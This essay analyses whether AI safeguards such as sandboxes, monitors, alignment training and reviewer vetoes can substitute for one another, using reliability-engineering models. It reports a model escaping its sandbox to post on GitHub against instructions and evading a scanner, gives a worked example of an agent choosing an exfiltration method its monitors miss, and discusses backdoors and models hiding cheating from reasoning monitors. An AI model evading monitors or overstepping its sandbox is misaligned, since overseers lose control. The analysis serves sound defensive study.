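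Monitoring and containment can depend on each other in the same way, because monitoring takes time. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert pointed to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expected its teams to pause the activity unless they could show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, so the process could take an hour.

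Suppose an agent needs 20 minutes to escape a weak sandbox and three hours to escape a strong one. Even with monitoring, it escapes the weak sandbox before anyone pauses it. It also escapes the strong sandbox if there is no monitoring, but with monitoring the company stops it in time. Two safeguards on one harm path can therefore be complements, which layers of protection analysis would not show because it uses fixed failure rates.

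Development economics offers examples of complements as well as substitutes. German banks could replace private fortunes as a source of capital, but no bank could replace a shoe factory's customers.

### Three pillars

The three-pillars model of AI safety assumes that if anyone deploys an unaligned AGI, it will almost certainly kill everyone. Under this model, preventing that requires some sufficient combination of technical alignment research, safety-conscious deployment decisions, and coordination among the organizations that could deploy an AGI.

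In one of the model's scenarios, DeepMind has almost finished an aligned AGI when it hears, wrongly, that Microsoft is about to deploy one. DeepMind's chief executive thinks its system is more likely to be safe than Microsoft's, so he deploys it before he is sure it is aligned, and it turns out not to be. DeepMind has good researchers and reasonable motives, but coordination fails.

Yet in this model the pillars can also largely replace one another. Success takes a total of 100 points, which could be split 33, 33 and 34 or 90, 5 and 5. Each pillar generally needs at least a small score. For example, even if alignment had a cheap and complete solution, leading developers would still have to adopt it. If the minimum is 5 points, all three pillars are indispensable, but a high score on one can make up for most of the shortfall in another. Some people who say that safety needs all three may mean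 only that none of them can be zero.

Nobody knows how to measure these points. The pillars also overlap. For example, a reliable way to read an AGI's intentions would be a success for alignment research and would also make deployment decisions much easier, because everyone could see which systems were safe.

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue that even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. If they are right, alignment isn't enough without a limit on how far systems' abilities exceed human understanding. But they would adjust the limit as confidence in alignment and security techniques grows, so they apparently expect progress on those techniques to partly replace it.

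### Plans that need everything to go right

Dickens, in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* (2026), counts eight conditions behind Google's safety plan of April 2025, which he considers the best from any frontier company. Among them are these:

- AI capabilities improve without unexpectedly large jumps.
- Tests bring out dangerous abilities where they exist.
- Google spends enough of its computing power on alignment research when it could do something more profitable.
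- AI that falls short of superintelligence can, in principle, solve alignment.

Dickens writes that the plan fails if any of the eight conditions fails. If each has a 90 percent chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent. That may be too pessimistic, because a company that is careful about one thing is often careful about others. If the conditions all held or failed together, the plan would have a 90 percent chance of working. Dickens acknowledges in a footnote that the joint probability is what counts, although plans with fewer conditions generally do better.

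He wants companies to add alternatives in case a condition fails. Google's plan already contains some. Google needs to be able to align the AI that will help with alignment research, spot misalignment in it, or use it safely while it is misaligned. If each of these independently has a 60 percent chance of being possible, the chance that at least one is possible is about 94 percent.

Dickens makes a good argument that the plan is fragile. His argument is weaker evidence that its safeguards are indispensable, because his remedy assumes that there are other ways to succeed. Several of the eight conditions also aren't safeguards. For example, no developer can ensure that alignment is the kind of problem an AI can solve. Dickens wrote most of the essay in 2025 and isn't sure what the companies' current plans are.

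One reader of the essay doubted that a broad plan is possible, because people have to build a chain of AI systems in which each reliably aligns its successor. Such a chain has the O-ring structure whatever the plan. If each of 20 handovers succeeds 99 percent of the time, all of them succeed about 82 percent of the time. A developer could still use several methods to check each handover, but it couldn't skip any handover.

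### When prevention fails

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that the companies' policies neglect a whole function, which is preparing companies, governments and cloud providers to respond together when prevention fails. The policies concentrate on preventing harm through tests, conditions for release and limits on use. One of his examples is a model that copies itself out of a company's systems but can't improve itself, so nobody knows how dangerous it is. The policies have no explicit trigger or procedure for that situation.

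Whether prevention and response can replace each other depends on the harm and on how much more prevention is possible. A hypothetical incident with a 1 in 100 chance of causing $100 million of damage has an expected loss of $1 million. A response that limits the damage to $20 million cuts the expected loss to $200,000, as does prevention that cuts the chance to 1 in 500. The company can therefore choose whichever is cheaper. If the damage would be immediate and irreversible, no response can replace prevention. If the company has already done all the prevention it can and the expected loss is still too high, only response can reduce it further.

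Mengesha doubts that prevention can guarantee containment, even if it works 99 percent of the time. But he says this doesn't weaken the case for prevention, which he thinks still matters most for existential risk. He claims that additional effort may now do more good if it goes toward response, which is a much weaker claim than saying response is indispensable.

The parts of a response are more clearly complements. If an escaped model is running on three cloud providers' machines and only two shut it down, it is still running. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file plans for a common set of scenarios. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organization would do and what resources it had set aside. The registry could reveal gaps before a crisis, and an organization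 that failed to act on its own trigger might forfeit a bond. Without something like this, he expects organizations to prepare too little, because each bears the cost of its own preparation while everyone shares the benefit.

### What OpenAI's safety cases require

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, come closest to an official statement that several safeguards are necessary. They state that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run" and that it should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring.

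But OpenAI can require every safety case to cover containment without claiming that every training run needs it to be safe. It calls the guidelines initial and expects them to change. In November it also described relying more on containment while alignment is uncertain. The guidelines are probably best read as requiring some of each safeguard and allowing trade-offs beyond that, like the three-pillars model. They also apply only to reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express points out, and not to the use of finished models.

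Some of the operating rules in OpenAI's training safety guidelines are stricter. According to 卜淑情's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. Someone other than the safety case's author looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent, and the training team has to reply. Senior reviewers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then each have a veto.

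A team that needs several approvals can't start a run without all of them, but a dangerous run goes ahead only if every reviewer misses the problem. If three reviewers each independently miss half of all dangerous runs, 1 in 8 gets through, and a fourth equally good reviewer could replace any of them. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold all the vetoes.

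Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but he doesn't think following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. A set of safeguards can be insufficient even if each one is necessary.

### Two harm paths

Most real arrangements include both safeguards that can replace one another and safeguards that are each needed. Safeguards that block the same path to harm can often replace one another, but a safeguard that blocks only one path can't replace one on a different path.

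Suppose that one attacker tries to misuse a model through the developer's service and another tries to steal the weights. The first has to get past three independent barriers, each of which fails with probability 0.1, so the attack succeeds with probability 0.1³, or 0.001. The thief faces one barrier, which fails with probability 0.05. If the two attacks are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

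1 − (1 − 0.001) × (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.051.

The probability that every barrier on a path fails is the product of the barriers' individual failure probabilities, as in the chemical plant. The probability of staying safe overall is the product of the probabilities of staying safe on each path, as in Kremer's factory.

| Arrangement | Misuse succeeds | Theft succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
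| Original | 0.1% | 5% | 5.1% |
| A fourth service barrier | 0.01% | 5% | 5.0% |
| Theft half as likely to succeed | 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Theft half as likely, one service barrier removed | 1% | 2.5% | 3.5% |

The fourth service barrier makes misuse ten times less likely to succeed but hardly changes the total risk. If the developer's limit is 4 percent, no number of service barriers is enough, because the risk from theft alone exceeds it. If the developer halves the chance of theft, it can remove any one of the three service barriers and still meet the limit.

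Better protection against theft is indispensable in this example, but no particular security measure has to be indispensable. A developer can restrict who has access to the weights, encrypt them, or cap how much data can leave the servers that hold them. These measures all guard against theft and can partly replace one another.

A single safeguard can also reduce the risk on both paths. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data makes the model less useful to both the thief and the customer. If filtering defeated half of the attacks on each path, the total would fall to about 2.5 percent, slightly lower than if the chance of theft were halved. The benefit against theft would probably be smaller, because a thief with the weights can train the missing knowledge back in. Anyone who claims that security is indispensable still has to consider safeguards like this one, which can be easy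 to miss in a simple list of paths and barriers.

### Many developers

The same reasoning applies to a field with several developers, since any of them could cause a disaster. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a low-lying island where each landowner builds a sea wall along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall and floods everyone, so the least careful owner, the weakest link, determines how safe the island is.

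AI developers resemble the landowners, but not exactly. Suppose that nine careful companies each have a 0.1 percent chance per year of causing a disaster that harms everyone, and a tenth, careless company has a 5 percent chance. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 5.9 percent. It falls to about 5.4 percent if all nine careful companies halve their risk, and to about 3.4 percent if only the careless one does.

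On the island, an owner with a high wall could lower it to the height of the lowest one without making a flood more likely. But if one of the nine careful companies became as careless as the tenth, the total chance of disaster would rise from 5.9 to about 10.5 percent, because its systems would be a second major source of risk. A careless competitor is therefore a poor reason to drop safeguards, unless doing so somehow reduces the danger from that competitor. Mengesha notes that Anthropic proposed to allow lower safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them, and counts this as a relaxation of its commitments.

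Theft comes closer to Hirshleifer's case. A thief who would accept any of several equally capable models will target the company with the worst security, so better security at the others doesn't stop him. If one model is far more capable than the rest, he will want that one, and its developer's security matters most.

The least careful developer doesn't always determine the overall risk. Its systems may be too weak to cause the harm, or the harm may fall only on its own customers, as when an agent deletes their files. One developer may also be able to protect everyone. Hirshleifer called this the best-shot case, and his example was a ring of anti-missile batteries around a city, where one successful shot is enough. An AI company might find and fix a flaw in widely used software before another company's agents could exploit it. Boaz Barak's hope that people can survive an unaligned superintelligence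 depends on defenders having this kind of advantage.

Where the least careful company determines the overall risk, careful companies gain most from raising everyone else's standards. OpenAI says it paused training even though this put it at a competitive disadvantage, and without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. It now proposes common standards so that companies that take more precautions don't fall behind. InfoCom reports that the proposal leaves open how to enforce its limits on capability. The companies that most need to follow a common standard may also be the least willing to agree to it.

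## Whether safeguards fail together

Most of the calculations so far multiplied failure probabilities, which is correct only if the safeguards fail independently. Three independent safeguards that each fail 1 time in 10 will all fail together 1 time in 1,000. If something can disable all three at once, they may fail together many times more often, and a developer that has replaced one good safeguard with several weaker ones has less protection than it thinks.

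Engineers often allow for this with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each barrier's failures comes from a cause that disables every barrier at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each of *n* barriers fails with probability *p*, they all fail together with a probability of roughly

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ.

Suppose that each of three barriers fails with probability *p* = 0.1, and that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause all three share. The probability that all three fail together is then 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 0.011. That is about 11 times the probability if the barriers failed independently, which is 0.001.

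| Arrangement | If all failures are independent | If a tenth share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two barriers | 0.01 | 0.018 |
| Three barriers | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Four barriers | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |
| Three barriers, plus one that the shared cause can't affect | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |

The first row applies to the chemical plant that replaced one good trip with two cheap ones. With a shared cause of this size, the two would fail together almost twice as often as the trip they replaced, and the plant would exceed its limit.

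Adding more barriers of the same kind soon stops helping, because the total risk can't fall below 0.01. A barrier that the shared cause doesn't affect cuts the risk tenfold. Even one that failed 3 times in 10 would lower it to about 0.003. Dung and Mai similarly conclude that, in alignment research, a technique that fails in different conditions from the others often deserves priority over a more reliable one that fails along with them.

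A shared cause of failure can make something indispensable that wasn't before. If the developer's limit is 0.005, the developer has to either remove the shared cause or find a barrier that the cause can't affect.

Safeguards sometimes fail together for ordinary reasons. A building's alarms, cameras and electronic locks may all run off one power supply. An aircraft with three copies of a critical part once crashed because a single vibration affected all three. An inspector can find such causes by tracing what each safeguard depends on, but safeguards can also fail together even when they share no parts.

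### Why separately built safeguards fail together

In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program for the same job, the computer runs all the versions, and the majority's answer counts. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that the teams' mistakes are related whenever some inputs are harder than others, although engineers had hoped that working separately would prevent this. The same argument applies to safeguards.

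Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a safeguard fails in situation *x*, when we pick the safeguard at random from all those that competent teams might have built. Pick two safeguards separately. In situation *x* they both fail with probability θ(*x*) × θ(*x*), so the chance that both fail in a random situation is the average of θ². The variance of θ is, by definition, the average of θ² minus the square of the average of θ. Rearranging gives

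P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the chance that both safeguards would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance in difficulty from one situation to another. Variance is never negative, so on average two separately built safeguards can't do better than independence, and they match it only if every situation is equally hard.

Suppose two teams each build a monitor that looks for AI agents smuggling data out of a company by checking for unusually large transfers. Each monitor misses 5 percent of ordinary attempts. In a tenth of all attempts the agent sends the data in many small pieces, and then each monitor misses 55 percent. Overall each one misses

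0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.1.

If the misses were independent, both monitors would miss 1 percent of attempts. In fact both miss

0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 0.0325.

The extra 2.25 percentage points are the variance in the miss rate across types of attempt. If one monitor misses an attempt, the agent probably used small pieces, which the other monitor also has trouble with. The chance that the second monitor also misses is therefore 32.5 percent instead of 10, even though neither team copied the other and the monitors fail independently within each type of attempt.

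With three such monitors, about 1.7 percent of attempts get past all three, compared with 0.1 percent if the monitors were independent. Adding more monitors still helps, unlike in the beta-factor example, but each new one soon catches only 45 percent of the attempts that the others missed, rather than the 90 percent an independent monitor would catch.

A majority vote can miss more attempts than a single monitor. When the agent uses small pieces, one monitor misses 55 percent of attempts, while a majority vote of three misses 57 percent. If most monitors are likely to be wrong, adding more makes the wrong answer more likely to win. A company can avoid this problem by pausing the agent when any one monitor raises an alarm, but it will get more false alarms.

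### Choosing safeguards with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams come from the same population and so find the same things hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989) dropped this assumption. They asked what happens if a customer makes the teams use different methods, and showed that different decisions during development are likely to lead to different behavior. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ₁ and θ₂, and the formula becomes

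P(both fail) = (average of θ₁) × (average of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, which happens when the situations that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Littlewood makes the same point about hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*: forced diversity can in theory make joint failures rarer than they would be if the failures were independent.

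In the smuggling example, suppose the second team builds a monitor that counts transfers and ignores their size. It easily notices many small pieces, but it misses 55 percent of the attempts in which the agent sends everything in one burst, which are another tenth of the total. It misses 5 percent of the rest. Each monitor still misses 10 percent overall. Both now miss

0.1 × 0.55 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.0075.

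That rate is lower than the 1 percent expected if the monitors failed independently, and less than a quarter of the rate for two monitors of the same kind. The company achieved it by choosing two monitors with different weaknesses, without improving either one.

This supports combining different types of safeguard, such as a sandbox and alignment training, rather than stacking several of one type. A software bug that breaks a sandbox has no obvious connection to a gap in a model's training. But nearly every safeguard is probably less reliable against a more capable model. If we count "a very capable model" as one of the situations, quite different safeguards may all be more likely to fail in it, which would make the covariance positive.

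### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

The best-known test of the theory's prediction is an experiment that Knight and Leveson published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, to write the same program from one specification. The program, a simplified part of an anti-missile system, reads simulated radar data, checks 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another.

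Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson used different tests for each program so that the testing wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program. They then ran each program on a million random inputs and compared its output with that of another program, which had already gone through several million test cases.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

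Programs written on opposite sides of the country could still fail together far more often than chance would predict. One from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from Irvine failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

Some shared failures came from the same misunderstanding. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is fine in theory but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Several others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered only one of the two ways this can happen. Other shared failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs. Knight and Leveson found this puzzling until they traced the failures to what the programs had to compute for those inputs. As Eckhardt and Lee's model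 predicts, the inputs were hard, and different programmers got them wrong in different ways.

Redundancy still helped a great deal. A single program failed about once in 1,400 inputs on average, while a group of three that took a majority vote failed about once in 25,000. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed only about once in a million inputs, so assuming independence would have overstated their reliability by a factor of nearly 40.

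### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had championed N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the student programmers had worked too casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the task was too small for the programs to differ much. They believed a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited an experiment of their own in which only one of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical to a fault in another version.

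Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that nobody at UCLA had tested for independence. Counting identical faults doesn't test for it, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson's programs also failed less often than those in the UCLA studies that published failure rates. The UCLA specification was longer, at 64 pages, partly because it told programmers which algorithms to use, which made the versions more alike.

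The reply is convincing on the main point. A later NASA study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, used 20 programs from four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, this study, which one of the critics took part in, also found that failures weren't independent. Groups of three programs failed about 30 times less often than single programs.

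But Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence didn't hold for their one application. Their factor of ten between expected and actual joint failures can't be applied to other software, let alone to AI safeguards. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) conclude that diversity clearly brings some improvement, but that experts disagree on how much, and that dependence in a particular system is hard to measure.

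One way around the problem is to test the whole system of safeguards and count how often it fails, instead of multiplying the safeguards' separate failure rates. This works if the acceptable failure rate isn't too low. British regulators accepted a rate of 1 failure in 1,000 demands for the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency. About 3,000 realistic tests without a failure would be good evidence for such a rate. But US aviation rules in effect allow critical aircraft systems one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't establish that failures are independent at such low rates, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

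An AI developer may be able to measure how often its combined safeguards fail to prevent small, frequent harms. For catastrophes that must almost never happen, the developer would have to argue that the safeguards fail for different reasons.

Some engineers have used redundant programs in a way that relies less on the programs failing independently. In the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps on the wings, and if they disagree by too much, the system disconnects and the crew use backup procedures. On Swedish railways, a similar disagreement turned the signals red. These systems only have to detect that one program is wrong, not work out which one, so they are in danger only when both programs make matching errors. An AI company could similarly pause an agent whenever two monitors disagree about it. This requires a safe state to fall back on, which is usually available for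 an agent, because it can be paused, but not for an aircraft in flight.

### Seven alignment techniques compared

No one has run an experiment like Knight and Leveson's on AI safeguards. The closest substitute is Dung and Mai's comparison of alignment techniques, which rests on argument instead of tests. They took seven techniques and seven conditions in which a technique might fail, and judged from the research literature which conditions threaten which techniques. The conditions are:

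- Cost: developers are unwilling or unable to pay what the technique costs them.
- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Early deception: models begin pretending to be aligned early in training.
- Collusion: AI systems work together against the people overseeing them.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
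- Difficult judging: checking an answer is hardly easier than producing it.
- Bad generalization: a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that threaten it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | People rate the model's outputs | All except cost and collusion |
| Learning from AI feedback | An AI rates the outputs using written principles | All except cost |
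| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | All except cost |
| Debate | Two AIs argue and a person picks the winner | All except early deception; cost is unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter concepts inside the model | Early deception and bad generalization |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | Cost; capability and collusion are unclear |
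| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, whose combined work trains a stronger one | Cost and bad generalization |

The first three techniques are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, but they share almost all of their weaknesses. Dung and Mai say this is because each technique adjusts a model that has already acquired most of its abilities in pretraining. A company that uses all three may therefore have little more protection than one would give. As some experimental support, Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and colleagues in which several standard alignment techniques together could fail to remove a hidden "backdoor", a trained-in tendency to misbehave whenever a certain trigger appears in the prompt.

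Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because the table lists only one condition, bad generalization, that clearly threatens both. The pairing is still speculative, because as far as Dung and Mai know, nobody has built debate into the training of a leading general-purpose model.

The details of the table are less certain than its overall pattern. The version published in July 2026 has the same table as the earlier preprint, and the text disagrees with it in three places. Dung and Mai call capability a failure mode for Scientist AI in the text, but the table marks this as unclear. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as susceptible to neither. Their discussion says representation engineering is not prone to bad generalization, but their detailed analysis calls this a key weakness. If the discussion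 is right, pairing representation engineering with debate looks even better. If the text is right about iterated amplification, early deception threatens five of the seven techniques instead of four.

The table also doesn't show how likely each failure condition is. Two techniques that share five failure conditions may fail together less often than two that share only one, if the five seldom arise and the one is common. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and expect later evidence to change it.

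The paper compares only techniques that try to make the model itself safe, which is its main limitation for judging whether safeguards can replace one another. It deliberately sets aside monitoring, evaluation and rules about how people use AI, but describes them as promising additions because they work so differently. Its result is a good reason not to count three kinds of feedback training as three safeguards, but it doesn't show whether a sandbox is likely to fail when alignment training does.

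Their list of conditions suggests a partial answer. A sandbox doesn't depend on the model's motives, so early deception threatens it much less than it threatens alignment training, unless the model behaves so well that the developer loosens the sandbox. Tests of behavior are vulnerable to early deception, and an AI monitor is vulnerable to collusion and to cases that are hard to judge. Extreme capability threatens all of them. If this is right, different types of safeguard share fewer weaknesses than the three kinds of feedback training do, but they are all still vulnerable to extreme capability, a threat that grows over time.

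### Models that make the same mistakes

Companies increasingly use language models to monitor other language models, so it matters whether models share blind spots. Two studies from 2025 measured this on ordinary questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On questions with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly similar errors even when their companies and designs differed.

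*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al.) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. When one model graded the answers of others, it gave higher scores to models that resembled it. A company that uses one of its own models to monitor another may therefore have a monitor that is lenient and has difficulty with the same tasks.

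Neither study measured how often two monitors miss the same attack, and agreement on wrong answers to exam questions is only indirect evidence about that. Still, both give reason to doubt that a company gets an independent second opinion by buying a monitor from a competitor. The trend is also unwelcome because companies would most want to use the most capable models as monitors.

AI has also revived interest in N-version programming by making code cheaper to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) explains that the cost of writing a program *N* times used to be a major obstacle, and that people are now experimenting with having language models write many versions. If one model or several similar models write them all, the versions may have more in common than those written by Knight and Leveson's students.

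### Attackers who choose the situation

Eckhardt and Lee's formula averages over situations that arise by chance, but an attacker creates hard situations deliberately. In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, OscarD (2025) argues that an intelligent adversary can probe every layer and aim at the weakest point of each. Above a certain level of skill, getting past many weak layers takes hardly more effort than getting past a few. No collection of consumer-grade firewalls and antivirus programs will stop government hackers who know of flaws that nobody else has found, so the money might be better spent on one very secure layer.

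Tests support part of this. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) report in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* that attackers can defeat layered filters on language models.

The smuggling example shows how much an agent gains if it always uses the method that the monitors handle worst.

| Monitors | Attempts missed if methods vary by chance | Attempts missed if the agent chooses its method |
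|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 55% |
| Two of the same kind | 3.25% | 30% |
| Two of different kinds | 0.75% | 2.75% |

Two monitors of the same kind lose most of their value against an agent that can choose whether to send data in small pieces or all at once. Pairing a monitor that checks the size of transfers with one that counts them also works less well against such an agent, but this pair lets through only about a tenth as many attempts as two monitors of the same kind. Small pieces get past the size monitor but alert the one that counts transfers, while sending everything at once avoids the count but alerts the size monitor.

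The advantage depends on the two tricks being incompatible. If the second monitor's weakness were data hidden in pictures, the agent could hide its data in pictures and send them in small pieces, and both monitors would miss 30 percent of such attempts. OscarD's objection is therefore strongest when an attacker can combine all the tricks it needs in one attempt. A developer should look for safeguards where evading one makes another harder to evade, not just safeguards that seem different.

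Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives a more optimistic answer. Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, considers what happens when AI lets attackers make huge numbers of original attempts. If each of *n* defenses fails with probability *p*, and attackers make *N* attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

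*L* = 1 − (1 − *pⁿ*)ᴺ.

When the chance of a breach, *L*, is small, it is roughly *N* × *pⁿ*, where *N* is the number of attempts, *n* is the number of defenses, and *p* is the chance that each defense fails. The risk grows in proportion to the number of attempts, but each added defense multiplies it by *p*, so a few more defenses can offset a very large increase in attempts. In one of Lohn's examples, ten weak defenses that each fail 43 percent of the time face five attempts, and the chance of a breach is about 1 in 1,000. If the number of attempts rises to five million, the defender needs about 17 more equally weak defenses to hold the risk at that level.

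Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so that a defense stays broken once they have broken it. Such an attacker will eventually get through every defense, but the layers give the defender time to notice the attack. Suppose there are 15 defenses, each takes about 20 attempts to break, and the defender has a 5 percent chance of detecting each attempt. If 100,000 separate attackers try, the chance that any of them gets through undetected is less than 5 percent. Doubling the number of defenses, the attempts needed to break each one, or the detection rate would lower that chance to about 1 in 100 million. This model assumes that the defender can remove an attacker and repair everything it broke. For an AI company, that would require noticing a stolen model or an escaped agent before the damage is done.

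The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Lohn's formulas assume independent defenses. If 1 percent of attempts instead used a trick that beats every defense at once, at least one of a thousand attempts would almost certainly succeed, however many defenses there were. So the number of attackers, which hardly matters when layers are independent, matters a great deal when they share even a small weakness. OscarD accepts that layers with only a small chance each of stopping an attack can still be very useful if defenders manage to make them less correlated.

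### Safeguards that weaken one another

Adding a safeguard can also make the existing ones worse. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards at nuclear sites may mean less security. Each new guard might be a traitor, guards who know that others are on duty may be less careful, and managers who feel well protected may take greater risks.

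Carelessness can cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. One reviewer who catches 90 percent of dangerous training runs misses 10 percent, and two who work independently miss 1 percent. If each relies on the other and catches only 70 percent, together they miss 9 percent, which is barely better than one careful reviewer. Below about 68 percent each, they do worse. Adding a second program doesn't make monitoring software less accurate, but the people who set its alarm thresholds and read its alerts may become less careful.

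Sagan's point about traitors also applies to protecting model weights. If each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking them, the risk of a leak is about 1 percent with ten people and nearly 10 percent with a hundred. A company that gives more staff access so that they can check on one another has to weigh the problems they might catch against the added risk of a leak.

Improving safeguards can make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* weighs the reliability that each version of a program gains from debugging against a possible loss of diversity among the versions. If developers debug every version with the same tests, the faults those tests miss will remain, and they may be the same in every version. An AI company runs the same risk if it tunes its filters, monitors and alignment training on one collection of known attacks. Each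 safeguard will do better against those attacks, but all of them may miss the same new one.

The clearest evidence that one safeguard can damage another comes from training. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on coding tasks and often wrote in its chain of thought that it was going to cheat. A second model monitoring this reasoning caught much of the cheating. The researchers also used the monitor in training, to penalize reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. Under too much of this pressure, the model learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. Dung and Mai worry that representation engineering may similarly teach models to deceive more effectively if developers combine it with training.

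A company that trains an agent against its monitor may mistake the result for success. Suppose the agent misbehaves in 10 percent of its tasks and the monitor catches 90 percent of those cases, leaving unnoticed misbehavior in 1 percent of all tasks. After the company trains against the monitor, the agent misbehaves in 5 percent of tasks, but the monitor catches only 40 percent of those cases. The share of tasks flagged falls from 9 percent to 2 percent, which looks like a large improvement, but the share with unnoticed misbehavior rises from 1 percent to 3 percent.

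## What the failures of 2026 show

In 2026 several safeguards failed at OpenAI and Anthropic while the companies were testing and using real systems. Four cases are documented well enough to compare which safeguard failed, what detected the failure, what replaced the safeguard, and how much harm followed.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that the company built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped when they ran into the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept looking for a way out. OpenAI's tests before it let staff use the model hadn't revealed this behavior.

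In one run, OpenAI told the model to report its results on a public benchmark only in Slack, but the benchmark's own instructions asked for results on GitHub. The model spent an hour getting out of its sandbox and posted them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other participants had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries cited it. In another run, the model worked around a scanner that had blocked it and said so in both its reasoning and its comments to the user.

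OpenAI paused access. It wrote new tests based on these failures, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole run instead of judging one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed some of the bad runs, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and it judged everything they missed to be low severity. One missed command would have killed every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but it timed out before it took effect, so the low rating may partly reflect luck. OpenAI then restored limited access, and had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks before it published its account.

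Limited use under supervision therefore found the dangerous behavior that testing had missed, but only after it had happened in actual use. Supervised use is an acceptable substitute for testing when the result is a leaked benchmark result, which does little harm, but not when the harm is irreversible.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on July 20, the same day its investigators connected its own agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

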